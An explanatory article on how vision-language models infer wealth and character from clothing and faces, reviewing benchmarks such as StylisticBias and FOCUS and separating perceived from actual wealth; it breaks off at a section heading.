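# Visual biases in vision-language models: inferring wealth and character from appearance, and what prompt instructions can correct

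## How a vision-language model comes to label a person in a photograph

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes images and text as input and produces text. Models such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen can caption a photograph, count the chairs in it or translate a street sign. Users can also ask about things the photograph doesn't show, such as whether a man in a suit is wealthy. The models tend to answer, and their answers change with the person's clothes. Visual bias here means a systematic change in the model's output about someone's wealth, competence or honesty when their appearance changes, even though appearance doesn't establish any of these.

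A model's answers are often used as data. Social scientists use vision-language models for content analysis, the systematic counting of what appears in large collections of media. In automated annotation, a model replaces human coders and is given their codebook, the written definitions of when each label applies. *From Codebooks to VLMs* (Prasse, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested models on climate-related images from X, drawing on a corpus of more than 1.2 million, while the hand-coded studies it reviews mostly cover between 350 and 1,900. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, on 158,000 examples that GPT-4 had written from image captions and object positions. Models' answers can also affect decisions about individuals. *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius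 and colleagues, 2026) lists hiring support, content moderation, educational assessment and judicial settings among the uses, and a wrong label there can count against the person.

### From pixels to the word "wealthy"

A user might give a vision-language model a photograph of a man in a dark suit in front of a plain wall and ask whether he is wealthy or poor. Most current models process such input with an image encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models more efficient.

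The image encoder first cuts the photograph into small squares called patches. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example size. At that size, a photograph 512 pixels square yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, each holding 768 numbers (256 pixels, three colour values per pixel). The encoder turns every patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers of self-attention, an operation in which each vector takes in information from the others. By the end, the vector for a piece of lapel may also reflect the tie, the face above it and the wall behind. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, caution that in their own experiments, too, the vectors that overlap an object can carry information from outside it. Information about the suit is therefore not confined to one set of vectors that an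 engineer could blank out.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token as a vector of a fixed length. The encoder's output does not have that form, and the projector converts it. In LLaVA the conversion is one matrix multiplication,

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is a matrix of numbers learned in training, and $H_v$ is a sequence of visual tokens with the same dimensions as word vectors. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network instead, which also compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into a single token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. The 1,024 patches of the example would become 256 visual tokens. The model then places these in its context alongside the words of the prompt, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the previous Qwen generation, notes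 that it treats them there like any other token.

From here on the process is ordinary text generation. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one, and the cycle repeats. For an answer of $L$ tokens, Liu and colleagues write the probability as

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

with $X_v$ for the image, $X_q$ for the prompt (their notation is slightly fuller) and $x_{<i}$ for the part of the answer already written. If the prompt allows only one word, nearly everything hangs on a single step. Suppose the model assigns 0.8 to "wealthy" and 0.2 to "poor". Those numbers are invented, but what happens next is standard. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds before the program draws a token. At a temperature of 0.2, which Kolli and colleagues used, it raises each probability to the fifth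 power and rescales, so odds of 4 to 1 become odds of 1,024 to 1. The user gets "wealthy" in practically every run, and the word alone gives no hint of how moderate the lean was.

The model produced "wealthy" because that was the more likely next word given the pixels, the prompt and the associations stored in its weights during training, none of which included the man's income.

Some recent models depart from the three-part design. In Qwen3-VL, the main visual tokens enter at the language model's input, and features from intermediate layers of the encoder join at its first three layers. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a model with no separate image encoder. A single matrix multiplication, with some position information and normalisation, prepares the patches, and the language model does the visual processing itself. Other Gemma 4 sizes keep a dedicated encoder of 150 or 550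 million parameters, according to Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide*. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) lists several more encoder-free models and describes them as closing the gap with modular models. None of these designs gives the model any new evidence about the man's finances.

### Caption matching in CLIP

Before models of this kind became common, researchers who wanted to label images without training a new classifier often used CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it scores how well a picture and a caption match but doesn't generate text.

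OpenAI trained it on images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. For each image, CLIP had to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets was the true companion. Someone who wants to sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats can then, in the example from OpenAI's *CLIP*, supply the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and take the better match. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, write the rule as

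$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \mathrm{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c))$$

Here $\phi_I(x)$ is the vector for the image, $\phi_T(t_c)$ is the vector for the caption of class $c$, and sim is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The label is whichever class scores highest. (Sarridis and colleagues count CLIP itself as a vision-language model. The narrower definition, a model that produces text, leaves it out.)

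To label a photo of a man in a suit, an annotator first writes candidate captions, such as "a photo of a wealthy person" and "a photo of a poor person". CLIP picks the caption that matches the photo more closely, even if both fit badly. It doesn't follow an instruction like "ignore the clothes" when one is added to a caption, because the text encoder encodes those words as part of the caption's vector. The annotator controls the result mainly by choosing the captions, and OpenAI warned that this choice can heavily influence both the model's performance and its biases.

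For the final step, CLIP compresses the whole photograph into one vector, whereas a text-producing model receives many visual tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GGSS*, a paper on reducing bias inside such models, that some of those tokens carry the face or clothing while many others carry pose or background. But the two kinds of model have related image encoders. LLaVA uses CLIP's, and the developers of Qwen2.5-VL first trained its encoder on a CLIP-style objective. Much of what a newer model extracts from an image of a suit therefore comes from training on images and their captions.

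### Looking rich and being rich

The label "wealthy" is ambiguous, and no improvement in the model will fix that. Anyone can check against the photograph that the man is wearing a jacket and tie, but "wealthy" could mean either that he looks rich or that he is rich. Whether he looks rich is a question about observers, so checking it means showing the photograph to a number of people and collecting their ratings. Checking whether he is rich requires a tax return, a bank statement or at least his own answer in a survey.

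Perceived wealth is how rich a person looks to observers. It is a valid thing to measure, but it depends on who is looking, and a panel of bankers may rate the same suit differently from a panel of students. Actual wealth is a fact about the person. It is what they own, while income is what they earn, and a prompt that offers only "wealthy" or "poor" does not specify which it means. The man in the photograph might be a hotel doorman, a defendant going to court, or a graduate who borrowed the suit for an interview. If observers agree that he looks rich, "wealthy" is the correct label for his perceived wealth in each case. The photograph does not support it as a label for his income, though he may well be rich.

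One could object that clothes carry some information about money, and they probably do. It is worth seeing how little that buys. Suppose 20% of the people in a collection are wealthy, and that 30% of the wealthy wear suits in their photographs against 10% of everyone else. Then

$$P(\text{wealthy} \mid \text{suit}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.43$$

The figures are made up, and they favor the suit as evidence of wealth by making it three times as common among wealthy people as among others. Seeing a suit more than doubles the probability that the wearer is wealthy, but an annotator who labeled everyone in a suit "wealthy" would still be wrong more often than right. The result would differ if the share of wealthy people in the population were different, but a single photograph doesn't show that share.

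Published tests handle the distinction between perceived and actual wealth in different ways. Kolli and colleagues begin their prompt with "Based only on visible appearance" and add that there is no correct answer, which suggests the question is about perceived wealth. But the answer options (wealthy or poor, home owner or renter, educated or uneducated) describe facts. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of question. In one task, the model sees two portraits and must pick the person who "appears to earn more". In another, it sees one portrait with an occupation and must choose an annual salary bracket, from below $20,000 to above $100,000. The salary question is about a fact, and the occupation is evidence for it in a way the face is not. In a further task, the model recommends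 a salary based on an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. This recommendation is a decision about what someone should earn, so its accuracy can't be checked against observers' impressions or a payslip.

So before writing any prompt, an annotator has to decide whether the label should record how wealthy a person looks or how wealthy they are. Perceived wealth is the right target for a study of how newspapers portray the rich, and a model that responds to suits may be doing what that study needs. The same labels would be the wrong data for studying the incomes of people who attend climate protests, even if the model produced them consistently.

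### Shortcuts, and the tools for finding them

A cue is any visible feature that changes the model's answer. A shortcut is reliance on a cue that often accompanies the right answer but does not establish it. Sarridis and colleagues use the term spurious attribute for a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not causally related to it. In one of their test sets, city cars usually appear on city streets and pickup trucks in the countryside. A model can do well by classifying the background, but this fails when a pickup truck is pasted onto a city street. Another test set concerns hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blonde people are men, so a model may use gender to predict hair colour.

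The suit is a shortcut when the model is supposed to report the man's actual wealth, but usually not when it is supposed to report his perceived wealth, since the suit is part of why observers think he looks rich. A critic who accuses a model of bias for responding to clothing needs to say which of these the model was supposed to report.

To find out whether a cue drives the answer, researchers use counterfactual images, which are versions of one image that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. The man in the suit would appear again with the same face, expression and wall, but in a hooded sweatshirt. If the answer changes from "wealthy" to "poor", the outfit caused the change. Chen and colleagues start from real photographs and use an image-editing model to change only the race and gender of the face, keeping clothing, pose and lighting the same. Kolli and colleagues generate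 500 artificial faces and make about 50 edits of each, one feature at a time. Their unedited portraits show head and shoulders, but their clothing edits show the whole body, so comparing the two changes the framing as well as the outfit. Comparing one full-body outfit with another avoids most of that problem.

These tests commonly use forced choice, where the model must pick one of the offered answers and has no option to decline, as in "Is the person in the picture (a) wealthy or (b) poor?" Because models can favour whichever option comes first, Kolli and colleagues ask each question in four arrangements of order and lettering, with three random seeds, for 12 answers per image. They discard refusals and compute the share of favourable answers. If the model chose "wealthy" for the man in 9 of 12 runs with the suit and 3 of 12 with the sweatshirt, the change of clothes would have moved that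 share by −0.5. The signed bias shift is the average of such changes over many people and questions. Forced choice is good at exposing a bias, but it cannot show that the model would have commented on the man's wealth without being asked. An annotation pipeline with the same format will also label every face, including those where "cannot tell" was the only defensible answer.

A prompt instruction is text given with the image that specifies how the model should answer, for example "Judge how rich this person looks, not how rich they are" or "Do not use clothing as evidence of income". It is the easiest correction to apply, since it needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. Sun and colleagues note that in the models they study, the projector computes the visual tokens before any contact with the prompt, so the wording cannot alter them. Visual information about a suit therefore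 reaches the language model regardless of the instruction, which can only change how the language model uses it. In an encoder-free model such as Gemma 4 12B, the separation is less sharp because one network handles both the picture and the prompt, but instructions don't necessarily work better there.

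## Clothing as a cue for wealth

Kolli and colleagues released the StylisticBias benchmark in June 2026 to test which visible features change a model's judgement of a person. Clothing changed the answers more than any other kind of feature, and answers to questions about style and wealth changed the most. But the published results don't show how much a suit alone raises the chance that a model answers "wealthy". A reported link between clothing and age also mostly disappears when outfits are compared with each other.

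### How StylisticBias scores an outfit

The researchers generated the 500 faces with Google's image generator Imagen 4, sampling from the 90 combinations of three ages, two genders, five ethnicities and three body types. They then used Google's image editor Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to make the edits, such as a beard, glasses or an outfit. They reviewed 90% of the images by hand. Of those, 98% passed, and the researchers regenerated those that failed.

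The models judged 15,726 of the roughly 25,000 images, because having every model judge all of them would have cost too much. These images cover 34 features, including nine outfits that range from business formal through casual and streetwear to "worn / distressed". The outfits don't include luxury fashion, because the editor's luxury outfits varied too much from face to face and few people dress that way every day.

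The judgements came from six open models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters: LLaVA-v1.6, Qwen3-VL, Pixtral, InternVL3, Gemma-3 and Gemma-4. Each image was tested on 25 forced choices, including wealthy or poor, stylish or unstylish, competent or incompetent, and honest or fraudulent. Each model received 12 prompts per choice for every image, or 300 prompts per image and about 4.7 million in total.

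Kolli and colleagues call the share of favourable answers the preference score. For an image $x$ and a question $i$, it is

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{n_i(x)} \sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{k=1}^{3} r_{i,j,k}(x)$$

Here $j$ runs over the four arrangements of the options and $k$ over the three random seeds. The value $r_{i,j,k}$ is 1 if the model picked the favourable option and 0 if it didn't, and $n_i(x)$ is the number of usable answers, at most 12. The shift is the difference between the edited image $x_v$ and the base portrait $x_b$ of the same person:

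$$\Delta_i(x_v) = \phi_i(x_v) - \phi_i(x_b)$$

The signed bias shift averages this over the set $\mathcal{P}$ of all pairs of a base portrait and a question:

$$\mathrm{SBS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(x_b,\, i) \in \mathcal{P}} \Delta_i(x_v)$$

The average shift across several questions can differ from the shift on every one of them, as an invented example with three questions shows. On a woman's base portrait, a model picks "wealthy" in 7 of 12 runs, "stylish" in 5 and "honest" in 8. After the editor puts her in a business suit, the model picks "wealthy" in 10 of 11 usable answers and "stylish" in 11 of 12, while "honest" stays at 8 of 12. The shifts are 0.909 − 0.583 = +0.326 for wealth, 0.917 − 0.417 = +0.5 for style, and 0 for honesty. Their average is about +0.28.

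Averaging can also hide a feature's effect. If a feature raises one person's score by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, the average signed bias shift is zero even though both scores changed. Kolli and colleagues therefore also report the absolute shift, which ignores direction.

### Which features and questions moved

About 15 of the 34 features account for nearly 80% of the total shift, regardless of direction. If every feature mattered equally, 15 would account for 44%. The paper's title refers to "a few" visual cues, which slightly understates the number. The averages in the appendix suggest that the 15 include all nine outfits, as well as features such as a full beard, red lipstick, messy hair and acne. Hair colour, moles and caps had almost no effect.

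In the signed averages, clothing (+0.046) only slightly exceeds facial hair (+0.042) and makeup (+0.037), mostly because worn-out clothes push answers down while suits push them up, and the two effects partly cancel. The average absolute shift from clothing ranges from 0.088 in Gemma-4 to 0.176 in Gemma-3.

Answers shifted most on whether a person was stylish or unstylish (+0.244), followed by wealthy or poor (+0.114). The shifts for honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness were near zero. Kolli and colleagues call this pattern semantic alignment bias, meaning that models rely on appearance most when the question is about something people conventionally judge by appearance.

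The +0.114 appears to be an average over all 34 features, including freckles and brown hair, not the effect of a suit. The other published numbers are consistent with this. The average shift over all features and questions is +0.0144, which adds up to 0.36 over 25 questions. The shifts for style and wealth alone add up to 0.358. So if both sets of averages weight the images in about the same way, the increases and decreases on the other 23 questions must roughly cancel out.

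Averaged over all 25 questions, business attire raises the favourable share by 0.117 for men and 0.111 for women, or about 0.114 overall. Neither the main results nor the appendix gives its effect on the wealthy-or-poor question alone. That effect is probably larger than 0.114, because answers to that question are so sensitive to appearance, but measuring it would require rerunning the released images.

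The suit affects more than style and wealth. An average shift of 0.114 over 25 questions adds up to about 2.85, and no question can shift by more than 1. Even if the suit turned every "unstylish" into "stylish" and every "poor" into "wealthy", those two questions would contribute only 2, so the other 23 would still have to rise by 0.037 on average. The actual average rise on those 23 must be larger, since many of the base portraits will have received some favourable answers already.

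Worn clothing had a stronger effect than business clothing, with a median absolute shift of 0.167 against 0.121 (1.38 times as large). Kolli and colleagues compare this to negativity bias, people's tendency to give bad signs more weight than good ones. The choice of garments could also explain the difference, because visibly distressed clothes are an extreme sign of poverty and the test did not include luxury fashion, the equivalent sign of wealth.

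The average shift ranged from +0.004 for Qwen3-VL to +0.027 for Pixtral. Gemma-4 shifted less than Gemma-3, but the reduction was smallest on the socioeconomic and appearance questions, where clothing matters most (42%, compared with up to 58% on personality and social traits). According to the paper's introduction, larger models show weaker effects, but its results don't clearly support this. Pixtral has 12 billion parameters to Qwen3-VL's 8 billion, and the Gemma-4 version tested uses about 4 billion active parameters to Gemma-3's 12 billion.

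The shifts were also uneven. The answers hardly changed in about two thirds of cases, but the favourable share changed by at least 0.25 in 18% of them. This is partly due to the forced-choice format, which can turn a small preference into a complete switch.

### Comparing one outfit with another

The outfit images differ from the base portraits in more than clothes. Kolli and colleagues point out the full-body framing, but the image prompts also differ. The base-portrait prompt asks for "documentary-style photography", a "non-model appearance" and "real-world imperfections", while the outfit prompt asks for a "professional photography style". A model might well judge someone more favourably in a professional-style picture, whatever they were wearing.

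Kolli and colleagues conclude that age amplifies the effect of clothes. The boost from business attire nearly doubles with age, from +0.085 for young faces to +0.126 for middle-aged and +0.163 for elderly ones, and every other outfit they compare across ages shows the same upward trend.

The casual outfit provides a check, since it comes with the same framing and the same style of photograph. Subtracting its shift from the business shift removes the base portrait altogether:

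$$\Delta_i(x_{\text{business}}) - \Delta_i(x_{\text{casual}}) = \phi_i(x_{\text{business}}) - \phi_i(x_{\text{casual}})$$

This comparison isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the published averages. Changing from casual to business clothes raises the average by about the same amount at every age: 0.064 for young faces (0.085 − 0.021), 0.072 for middle-aged faces (0.126 − 0.054) and 0.066 for elderly faces (0.163 − 0.097). The table gives the same difference for the other outfits whose averages were clearly different from casual.

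| Outfit | From base portrait: young | Middle-aged | Elderly | From casual outfit: young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional / business | +0.085 | +0.126 | +0.163 | +0.064 | +0.072 | +0.066 |
| Formal / evening | +0.082 | +0.127 | +0.171 | +0.061 | +0.073 | +0.074 |
| Smart casual | +0.082 | +0.126 | +0.173 | +0.061 | +0.072 | +0.076 |
| Vintage / retro | +0.061 | +0.096 | +0.144 | +0.040 | +0.042 | +0.047 |
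| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 | −0.088 | −0.076 | −0.080 |
| Worn / distressed | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.148 | −0.195 | −0.227 | −0.245 |

Most of the growth with age is an increase shared by every outfit, including casual clothes. The wider framing or more polished photography could cause this increase. The models also judged elderly faces less favourably to begin with, which could explain it by leaving more room for improvement. The subtraction can't separate these explanations, but none of them is specific to suits.

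Compared with the base portrait, streetwear lowers inferred wealth for young people and raises it slightly for old people, and Kolli and colleagues suggest that its interpretation depends on age. But streetwear lowers inferred wealth by about 0.08 at every age when the comparison is with casual clothes.

By contrast, the penalty for worn clothing grows with age when measured against casual clothes, from 0.195 for the young to 0.245 for the elderly, though it seems to shrink in the original figures. The penalty is three to nearly four times as large as the benefit of business attire. These multiples are based on differences between means, so they aren't directly comparable with the reported ratio of 1.38, which uses medians. Still, the larger effect of worn clothing is clearly not a product of the framing.

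Some interactions remain after subtracting the shifts for casual clothing. Business attire raises scores by 0.094 for thin people and 0.167 for obese people. Without the casual shifts, which are 0.041 and 0.063, the gains are 0.053 and 0.104, so business attire raises scores about twice as much for obese people as for thin people. These differences are averages over 25 questions and don't measure judgments of wealth specifically. They also come from rounded figures without error bars, so the small differences between age groups mean little.

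### Colour of clothing in free descriptions

In *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the colour of a person's clothing affects how vision-language models describe them. They generated 18,360 images of people at work in 102 occupations, with five scenes for each, varying gender, race and clothing colour (white, red or blue). They then gave each image to eight open models with the instruction "Describe this person objectively," which let the models answer freely instead of choosing between set options.

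The scoring rests on the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology on which people judge others mainly by warmth (are their intentions good?) and competence (can they carry them out?). A program turned each description into a vector and measured how far it pointed towards words such as "capable" and "intelligent", and how far towards words such as "friendly" and "trustworthy". Since the two directions overlap, the competence score takes out what warmth already explains:

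$$\alpha_c = \frac{d_c - d \cdot d_w}{1 - d^2}$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_w$ are the description's similarity to the competence words and the warmth words, and $d$ is the similarity between the competence and warmth directions.

All eight models scored the red images higher on competence and the blue images higher on warmth. The differences are statistically significant but small, at roughly 0.05 to 0.19 standard deviations of the paired differences. This estimate divides the reported t-statistics by the square root of the number of matched pairs, which is 6,120 for each colour comparison if every image was included.

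It's also not certain that clothing is responsible, because the editing changed the colour tone of whole images. The blue versions came out darker than the white ones, with about 5% less red and green and slightly less blue. The scoring may also be a problem, because "bright" is one of the competence words that Choi and colleagues found linked to red or white pictures. A description of a bright red shirt could raise the competence score without any comment on the wearer's mind. The study does establish that changing the colour alters a model's free description of a person. But it didn't measure perceived wealth, and a navy suit could easily look richer than a red one while scoring lower on competence.

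### Job candidates and a $2.43 necklace

StylisticBias tested small open models, so it does not show whether the most capable commercial models respond to clothing in the same way. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that they do, though neither isolates the effect of clothing.

Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose between pairs of pictures in four tasks, one of which was picking a job candidate. An image editor altered each picture to make it more appealing, and in further rounds of editing the researchers kept whatever a judging model preferred. They then looked for patterns in the changes. For job candidates, leading themes included "addition of formal business attire" and a move to a professional setting. A single edit using a plain instruction based on the themes worked slightly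 better than the full multi-round optimisation.

The suit is informative because the process added it without being instructed to. But the process also changed the background and other details, so the study doesn't isolate the suit's effect. Choosing a candidate is also different from judging someone's wealth.

Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, tested whether a wearer's clothes affect the apparent value of an object. She bought a gold-tone necklace for $2.43 and photographed it in four ways: lying flat; at a party; with a tailored blazer against a wood-panelled wall; and with an open flannel shirt and a backwards cap in a recycling yard. Four mid-2026 models estimated its price in about ten separate sessions per picture.

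All four models estimated a higher price for the necklace in the formal picture than in the picture of it lying flat, by a factor of 3.30 for Claude Fable 5, 2.28 for Kimi K3, 1.96 for GPT-5.6 and 1.87 for Grok 4.5. The estimate for the necklace lying flat is a better baseline than the price on the receipt, because every model overestimated the price many times over even with nobody in the picture.

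The other price estimates did not consistently rise with how expensive the clothes looked. GPT-5.6 gave its highest estimate, $128.50, for the party picture, about twice its estimate for the blazer picture. Grok 4.5 estimated a higher price when the necklace was worn than when it was lying flat, but its estimates for the blazer and flannel shirt pictures did not clearly differ. The pictures also differed in background, lighting and pose, and the test used only one necklace and one wearer.

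Lee then replaced the photographs with written descriptions and tested six models, two of which gave few or no usable answers to pictures. All six priced the necklace 2.2 to 3.9 times as high when its wearer was formally dressed as when the wearer was in the yard. The descriptions weren't perfectly matched, since one mentioned different earrings. Even so, words like "tailored wool blazer" seem to be enough to raise the price, which suggests that the effect comes partly from associations in the language model and not only from how it processes images.

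### How people read status from dress

People draw the same kind of inference from an early age. According to *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception*, a review of psychological research, Western children as young as four infer social status from whether jeans, mittens or backpacks look new or worn. Adults notice subtler differences, rating men in tailored suits as more successful and better paid than men in off-the-rack suits. They also rate people in richer-looking clothes as more competent after seeing them for 129 milliseconds, and still do so when researchers tell them that clothing is a poor guide to competence or instruct them to ignore it.

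*The Interplay Between Economic Status and Attractiveness* (Gouda-Vossos, Brooks and Dixson, 2019) describes the closest human counterpart to the wealthy-or-poor question. About 1,000 participants rated photographs of 12 men and 12 women; some saw each person in business attire and others in casual attire. Both versions were full-body pictures on a white background, so the comparison avoids the framing problem in StylisticBias. Participants rated each person's earnings from 0 to 100, where 50 meant earning more than half of full-time workers of the same sex.

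For people pictured alone, attire accounted for 83% of the variation in perceived earnings that remained after controlling for the person's sex, but only 2% of the corresponding variation in attractiveness. In pictures with a companion of the opposite sex, where the analysis used individual ratings, the figure for earnings was 32%. In an earlier study in the same paper, men in business attire averaged 65 on the earnings scale and men in casual attire averaged 39. These were different men in different stock photographs, so clothing may not explain the whole gap.

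Someone in business attire also looked richer next to a companion in business attire than next to one in casual clothes. Human raters labelling news photographs may therefore judge the wealth of a person in the same suit differently depending on what others in the photograph are wearing.

The models match this research in direction. Business clothes raise their judgements of wealth, worn clothes lower them, and answers to questions about status change more than answers to most others. It is less clear whether the match extends to character. *Distrust as a form of inequality* used men's outfits chosen to differ in status, and raters scored the high-status set at 5.57 and the low-status set at 3.46. The high-status outfits also scored higher on perceived trustworthiness, at 5.22 against 4.04. In StylisticBias, trustworthiness judgements hardly changed, but that result averages over hair colour,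 piercings and all the other attributes, so a suit could raise perceived trustworthiness without noticeably changing the average.

The sizes of the effects are even harder to compare, because a position on an earnings scale and a share of forced choices are different units. Cherep and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since they also showed their edited pictures to 154 people. Across all four tasks, a single round of editing raised the probability of a picture being chosen by 0.26 to 0.32 for people and by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for models. This suggests that models are about as easy to sway as people, although most of the pictures showed products, houses and hotels. For clothing and wealth, no study here tested people and models with the same question about the same photographs. An annotator who wants labels for perceived wealth would need that comparison, because a model could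 rate people in suits as wealthier, as people do, but exaggerate the difference.

A model whose wealth ratings match people's can still be wrong about actual wealth. *Clothing and People* (Aghaei, Parezzan et al., 2017) describes this problem using the lens model from psychology, which separates three correlations: between a person's real state and their clothing, between their clothing and what an observer infers, and between the real state and the inference. If the observer's judgement depends on income only through clothing, and the relationships are linear, the third correlation is the product of the first two. Suppose income correlates with formality of dress at 0.3, and a model's wealth rating correlates with formality at 0.9 (both numbers are invented). The rating then correlates with income at only 0.27, and making the model respond more consistently to formality could raise that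 to 0.3 at most.

The correlation between clothes and circumstances also varies between groups. *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception* describes a study of university staff in which formal dress corresponded to the men's actual status. Relying on it made observers more accurate about the men, but they didn't rely on it when judging the women.

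## Judgements from the face when clothing stays the same

Kolli and colleagues kept the face and changed the outfit. Other researchers have kept the clothes the same and changed the person's race, gender, facial shape or attractiveness. Models respond to all of these, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. A model that has to pick one of two faces, with no other information about the people, can pick the same type of face nearly every time. The effect is smaller when the model judges one person at a time or is also given a biography, and for some models it is hard to distinguish from chance.

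### What comes with a face in an ordinary photograph

Suppose a researcher downloads photographs of men and women, asks a model to guess each person's income, and gets higher guesses for the men. If more of the men wear suits or sit in offices, the suits and offices may fully explain the difference. Comparisons by race have the same problem when one group appears more often in, for example, sports photographs. More photographs of the same kind don't help, because they have the same imbalance.

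In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues measured how well other image content predicts a person's gender in four photo collections used to test for gender bias. They trained classifiers to guess gender from partial information about each photograph, with equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that received only a list of detected objects, which can include clothes such as a skirt, was right 71% to 81% of the time. One that saw the background with the person blacked out was right 58% to 66% of the time, and one that received only the colours of the image shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels was right 56% to 68% of the time. A model could therefore give quite different answers for men and women in these collections without reacting to anyone's face.

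### PAIRS, an early set of parallel images

Image generators let researchers keep the scene and change the person. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used Midjourney to create PAIRS, a set of 200 images. Each of its 50 scenes has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman in nearly identical surroundings. They gave the images to four research models from 2023, including the original LLaVA.

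They also defined an unbiased answer, which many later papers don't do. If the picture doesn't show whether someone is wealthy, the model can answer that it's unclear. Or it can use another cue, such as a business suit or expensive jewellery, as long as the distribution of its answers is the same for all four people. A model that labels everyone in a suit wealthy meets this second standard, because its labels don't differ by race or gender, even though some may be wrong.

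The researchers asked four models five questions about the status of people in 20 everyday scenes, such as cooking or riding a bus, including whether the person was wealthy or poor. Three models gave white people higher status overall, and the difference was statistically significant in two. Three models also called white people wealthy more often. The forced-choice answers showed no significant racial difference in ten ambiguous scenes, such as a person opening a window who might be a burglar or the homeowner.

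The models seemed more biased when they described the same ten scenes freely. When the person wore an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words linked to crime or prison for the Black man, and none did for the white woman. One model wrote that the orange suit made the white woman feel like a hard worker. A forced choice can therefore miss a bias that appears when the model writes freely, though this comparison comes from only a handful of pictures.

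PAIRS is mostly of historical interest now. The models are old, the set is small, and the generator left minor differences in the backgrounds.

### FOCUS and REFLECT

Chen and colleagues applied the method to real photographs in January 2026. They called their image set FOCUS and their set of tests REFLECT. They chose 48 photographs, eight each of CEOs, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks. They then used Google's image editor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and five racial groups (white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern), for a total of 480 images.

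The edits mostly changed the face, with an average measured difference between versions of 0.141 inside it and 0.022 outside it, but they also altered facial expression in 12% of the images. They leave bodies and clothes unchanged, so the female version of a male lawyer still has his suit and shoulders. This mismatch seems to affect the results somewhat, because the gender gap in salary answers was about a quarter smaller where face and body matched than where they didn't.

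The first task is a forced choice between two versions of the same photograph. The ten versions make 45 pairs, or 2,160 pairs per question across all the photographs. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same image twice. To summarise how lopsided the choices were, they computed

$$\mathrm{Pol} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij} - 0.5|$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons in which group $i$ beat group $j$. Zero means that every pairing was even, and 0.5 means that the same group won every time.

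When asked who appears to earn more, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured one group 93% of the time in the average pairing. The figure was 92% for GPT-5, 89% for Llama 3.2 and 88% for Qwen3-VL-Plus. Male versions usually beat female ones, white versions generally ranked high, and Black women lost to nearly every other group. When the models were asked which person they would feel more comfortable asking for directions, female versions did better and the choices were less extreme.

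These effects are very large for a change of face alone, but the prompt instructed the model to estimate the snap judgements that people in general would make from someone's looks, including stereotyped or socially unacceptable ones. A model that had learned that many people assume Black women earn less would follow this instruction by choosing the white man, even if its own estimates of income didn't reflect that stereotype. The results show that the models have learned the stereotypes and will apply them on request, but not how they would answer a plain question about income. Because no human panel judged the same pairs, it's also unclear whether the models reproduce society's judgements accurately or exaggerate them.

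Chen and colleagues tested whether the prompt's wording matters by describing the two images as the same person in two versions, as two people edited from one original, or as two different people. On a subset of 180 pairs, changing the description flipped between 0.7% and 2.7% of the choices, and the ranking of the groups hardly changed. Removing the instruction to imitate society would have been a more useful test, but the reported comparison does not include it.

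The salary recommendation task has no such instruction. The model plays a hiring manager who receives an occupation, a short biography and a portrait, and must name a salary. The researchers combined 50 biographies per occupation with every portrait, for 24,000 recommendations. With Llama 3.2, race had a statistically significant effect in all six occupations. With GPT-5, only one of 18 tests (for race, gender and their combination in each occupation) was significant at the usual 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in between, with significant race effects for cooks, nurses and teachers.

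GPT-5 chose the favoured group in 92% of pairings but showed no clear effect of race when it judged single portraits with biographies. The biography is a likely reason, since it gives the model something relevant to use. Another is that the second task didn't tell the model to imitate society. Comparing two faces directly also makes race much more conspicuous than a single portrait does. Because the tasks differ in all three respects, the study can't show which mattered most.

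### Jensen-Shannon divergence and the share due to context

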